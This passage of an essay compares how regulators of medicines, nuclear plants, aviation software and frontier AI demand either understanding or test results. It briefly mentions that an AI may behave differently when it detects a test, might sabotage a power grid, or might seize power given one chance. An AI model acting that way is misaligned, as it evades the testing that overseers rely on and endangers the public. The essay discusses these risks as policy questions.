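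His colleagues knew exactly what each device had to do and what temperatures, vibrations and other stresses it would meet. They also had models that started from the tolerances of the parts and predicted the performance of the whole. The steel cantilever is a simple example. Its deflection is proportional to L³/(EI), so if the length could be off by 1 per cent, the stiffness of the steel by 3 per cent and the value for the cross-section by 2 per cent, the deflection could be off by about

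3 × 1 + 3 + 2 = 8 per cent

The calculated deflection of 1.7 mm could therefore really be as much as 1.8 mm.

Engineers then test the device to check both whether it passes and whether the model is right. If the beam sinks by 2.6 mm, it easily meets a limit of 5 mm. But the model predicts at most 1.8 mm, so it must be missing something, such as a loose bolt at the wall. Byrnes says that good teams collect a lot of data this way to discover problems nobody had thought of. The sensor for the Parker probe worked on its first flight, although nobody could test it in the sun's atmosphere beforehand.

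Byrnes wrote the essay partly to answer Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who had urged AI safety researchers to adopt other engineers' practices and write detailed specifications. Byrnes thinks nobody can yet write such specifications for AGI. His example is an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how Bezos should run a cloud computing business, because the modern version of that business did not exist. The AI would be valuable because it could do things that nobody had thought to specify.

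He nevertheless thinks developers will eventually need the same kind of deep understanding. They can test an AGI safely in some ways, but it has to behave well the first time it has a real chance to seize power, and there may be no second attempt. He suggests that a specification might describe the system's motives instead of its actions, but admits he doesn't know how to write one.

Several readers thought Byrnes had set too high a standard. One suggested making AI highly reliable at much narrower tasks, for example by getting a single run of a language model to succeed 99.99 per cent of the time. That would be useful, but an agent that needed 10,000 such runs in a row would finish without a failure only 37 per cent of the time, assuming failures were independent. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Engineers need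 understanding to predict what will happen when conditions change.

Another reader recommended the methods of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which start with the outcomes to prevent and the conditions in which they could happen, so engineers don't have to specify everything a system should do. But Byrnes had already considered rules such as "don't break the law", and said that nobody knows how to make an AI follow even one of them as reliably as engineers expect a missile's guidance system to work.

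### The software understanding gap

Most ordinary software also falls well short of those standards. In January 2025 America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the defence research agency DARPA, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the National Security Agency published *Closing the Software Understanding Gap*. It defines software understanding as the practice of building and assessing software-controlled systems to "verify their functionality, safety, and security across all conditions", including abnormal and hostile ones. The gap arises because manufacturers build software much faster than they improve their ability to understand it.

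Programmers can know what every line of code does without knowing how the program will behave in every situation. In 2007, twelve F-22 fighters were flying from Hawaii to Japan when an onboard computer crashed as they crossed the International Date Line. The planes lost navigation, fuel and communication systems. The route was known in advance, so someone could have asked what the software would do at that line.

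CISA and its partner agencies want operators of critical systems to be able to answer such questions about their software rigorously and quickly. Operators now rely on manufacturers' assurances that the software was developed securely, on lists of its components and on monitoring. The agencies consider this inadequate for national security. They recommend more investment in formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program has certain properties, and ask manufacturers to let trusted third parties assess their software. They apply these aims and recommendations to AI systems too.

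The agencies' evidence is mainly a list of expensive failures, and not all of these resulted from poor understanding of software. For example, the criminals who disrupted an American fuel pipeline in 2021 got in with a stolen password. The agencies say the gap is widening at an accelerating rate, but they give no measure of it. Sandia National Laboratories' *The National Need for Software Understanding* (2025) reports that most experts at a workshop thought a 10- to 100-fold improvement was possible and saw many non-technical obstacles to it. Nobody could confirm such an improvement without an agreed unit of understanding. Other parts of the government have taken up the idea anyway, and NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2026) calls it directly relevant to the agency's missions.

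The agencies' definition is about verification, so a computer could in principle do all of it without anyone learning much. Even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification. As Bloomfield points out, people would still have to judge whether the model behind the proof fits the real world and use the result to make a decision.

### Bloomfield's two documents

Robin Bloomfield, who studies safety at City St George's, University of London, fears that safety cases are turning into paperwork. He expects AI to make this worse, because it can produce a coherent safety argument that nobody involved understands. He therefore proposes that engineers set out their understanding in two documents. His proposal builds on Elgin's idea that an account needs to be true enough for its purpose.

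The first, the Understanding Basis, is a structured argument that the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision. It sets out the evidence, assumptions and simplifications, and explains why the simplifications are acceptable. It also records how people have challenged the argument, how confident they are in it and what might overturn it, including events that don't fit anyone's existing ideas. Bloomfield wants to build in "designed friction", meaning pauses and prompts that make reviewers question an argument before they accept it.

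In the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement, each person involved explains what they understand and why it is enough for their role. The statement covers the system and its surroundings, the evidence for and against its safety, the reasoning, and any remaining doubts, which should include even a vague sense that something doesn't fit. Both the manager who approves a reactor and the engineer who prepared the analysis would have to write one.

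A Basis for the decision to prescribe flecainide might have helped heart doctors in 1986. They would have had to list the assumption that fewer extra heartbeats mean fewer deaths, and state what evidence would count against it. Someone might then have noticed that no trial had tested the assumption. But the doctors might equally have written a confident, well-organised Basis that convinced their reviewers.

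Bloomfield suggests ways to check that people understand what they sign. Reviewers could receive a plausible argument with a hidden flaw, retell a formal argument as a story, or defend it without software. These are better tests than asking people to rate their own understanding. But Bloomfield describes the work as preliminary, and trials are still to come. Nobody yet knows whether the documents would improve decisions or just add paperwork.

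### What AI developers have to show

Hubinger's proposal that developers prove they understand their models has had little influence on the rules that apply to developers. The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between 2023 and 2025 mostly rely on tests of what a model can do. If a model can give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, for instance, the company must add safeguards, but it doesn't have to explain how the model can give that help. Anthropic's 2024 policy came closer to requiring understanding. Before using models that could automate much of its research, the company would have to make a case that identified the main risks from a model with unwanted aims and explained how the company had reduced them. That case could include evidence from inside the model but didn't have to.

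The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Developers must also document their design choices and the assumptions behind them. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 adds that they should explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. Describing those conditions means answering a what-if question, though a developer could do so entirely from test results. For AI in high-risk uses such as recruitment, the Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to properly understand its abilities and limitations. An experienced operator could meet that standard with empirical knowledge.

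California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to understand how their models work.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that people's ignorance of how AI models work was unacceptable, and called for faster progress in interpretability. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined legislation for companies that build the most advanced models. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside tests, put evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next. They could study the model during that time, but none of these measures would require them to reach a certain level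 of understanding.

| Technology | What people must explain | What they may simply test | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| New medicine in the US | Nothing about the mechanism, but the label must admit if it is unknown | Whether the drug is safe and works | FDA |
| US medicine that nobody can ethically test for effectiveness in people | How the harm arises and how the drug prevents it | Effects in animals and safety in people | FDA |
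| Drug factory that follows the FDA's voluntary guidance | All critical sources of variability | Whether predictions of quality are accurate | The company, then the FDA |
| British nuclear power station | The hazards and how the plant controls them | The performance of parts and materials | The operator, then the Office for Nuclear Regulation |
| Conventional airliner software | Why each part of the code is there | Whether the code meets its requirements | Aviation regulators |
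| Machine learning in aviation, under EASA's 2024 proposals | The operating conditions, the choice of data and the outputs that people rely on | Performance on new data | EASA |
| Most capable AI models in the EU | Design choices and why the remaining risks are acceptable | Dangerous abilities and weaknesses | The developer, then the European Commission |

### The case for each choice

Medicine provides the best argument for requiring only tests. If regulators had insisted on a known mechanism, patients would have waited at least 74 years for aspirin, and surgeons might still have no general anaesthetics. Such a rule would also reward companies for plausible explanations, like the one for heart drugs. Regulators can apply a testing rule by a deadline and defend it in court. A strict rule requiring understanding would in effect ban large language models, since the largest trained network that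 the Alignment Research Center more or less fully understands has 32 weights. People who want a ban, as Soares might, could argue for one directly.

But tests work well for medicines partly because a pill can't detect that it is in a trial, and thousands of people can take it before it goes on general sale. It also usually harms patients one at a time, and doctors can stop prescribing it. Nuclear regulators have none of these advantages when they consider a meltdown, so they ask for an explanation of how the plant will prevent one.

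A language model resembles a medicine in some ways and a reactor in others. Developers can run millions of cheap tests to measure how often a model gives wrong medical advice. They can't safely test whether it would sabotage a power grid if it had the chance, and a model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test. Regulators could therefore accept test results for common, recoverable failures and demand explanations for rare, catastrophic ones. However, developers are least able to provide explanations where they would matter most, and regulators may be tempted to accept weak ones if nobody can meet the rule.

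Regulators could start with requirements that developers can already meet. Developers could write down their predictions before each safety test, as high-reliability engineers do, and report where they were wrong. They could also publish something like a drug label, stating which of a model's important behaviours they can explain, at what level of description, and which they know only from tests. Most entries would read "unknown", and hospitals, banks and insurers could take that into account when deciding what to use the model for.
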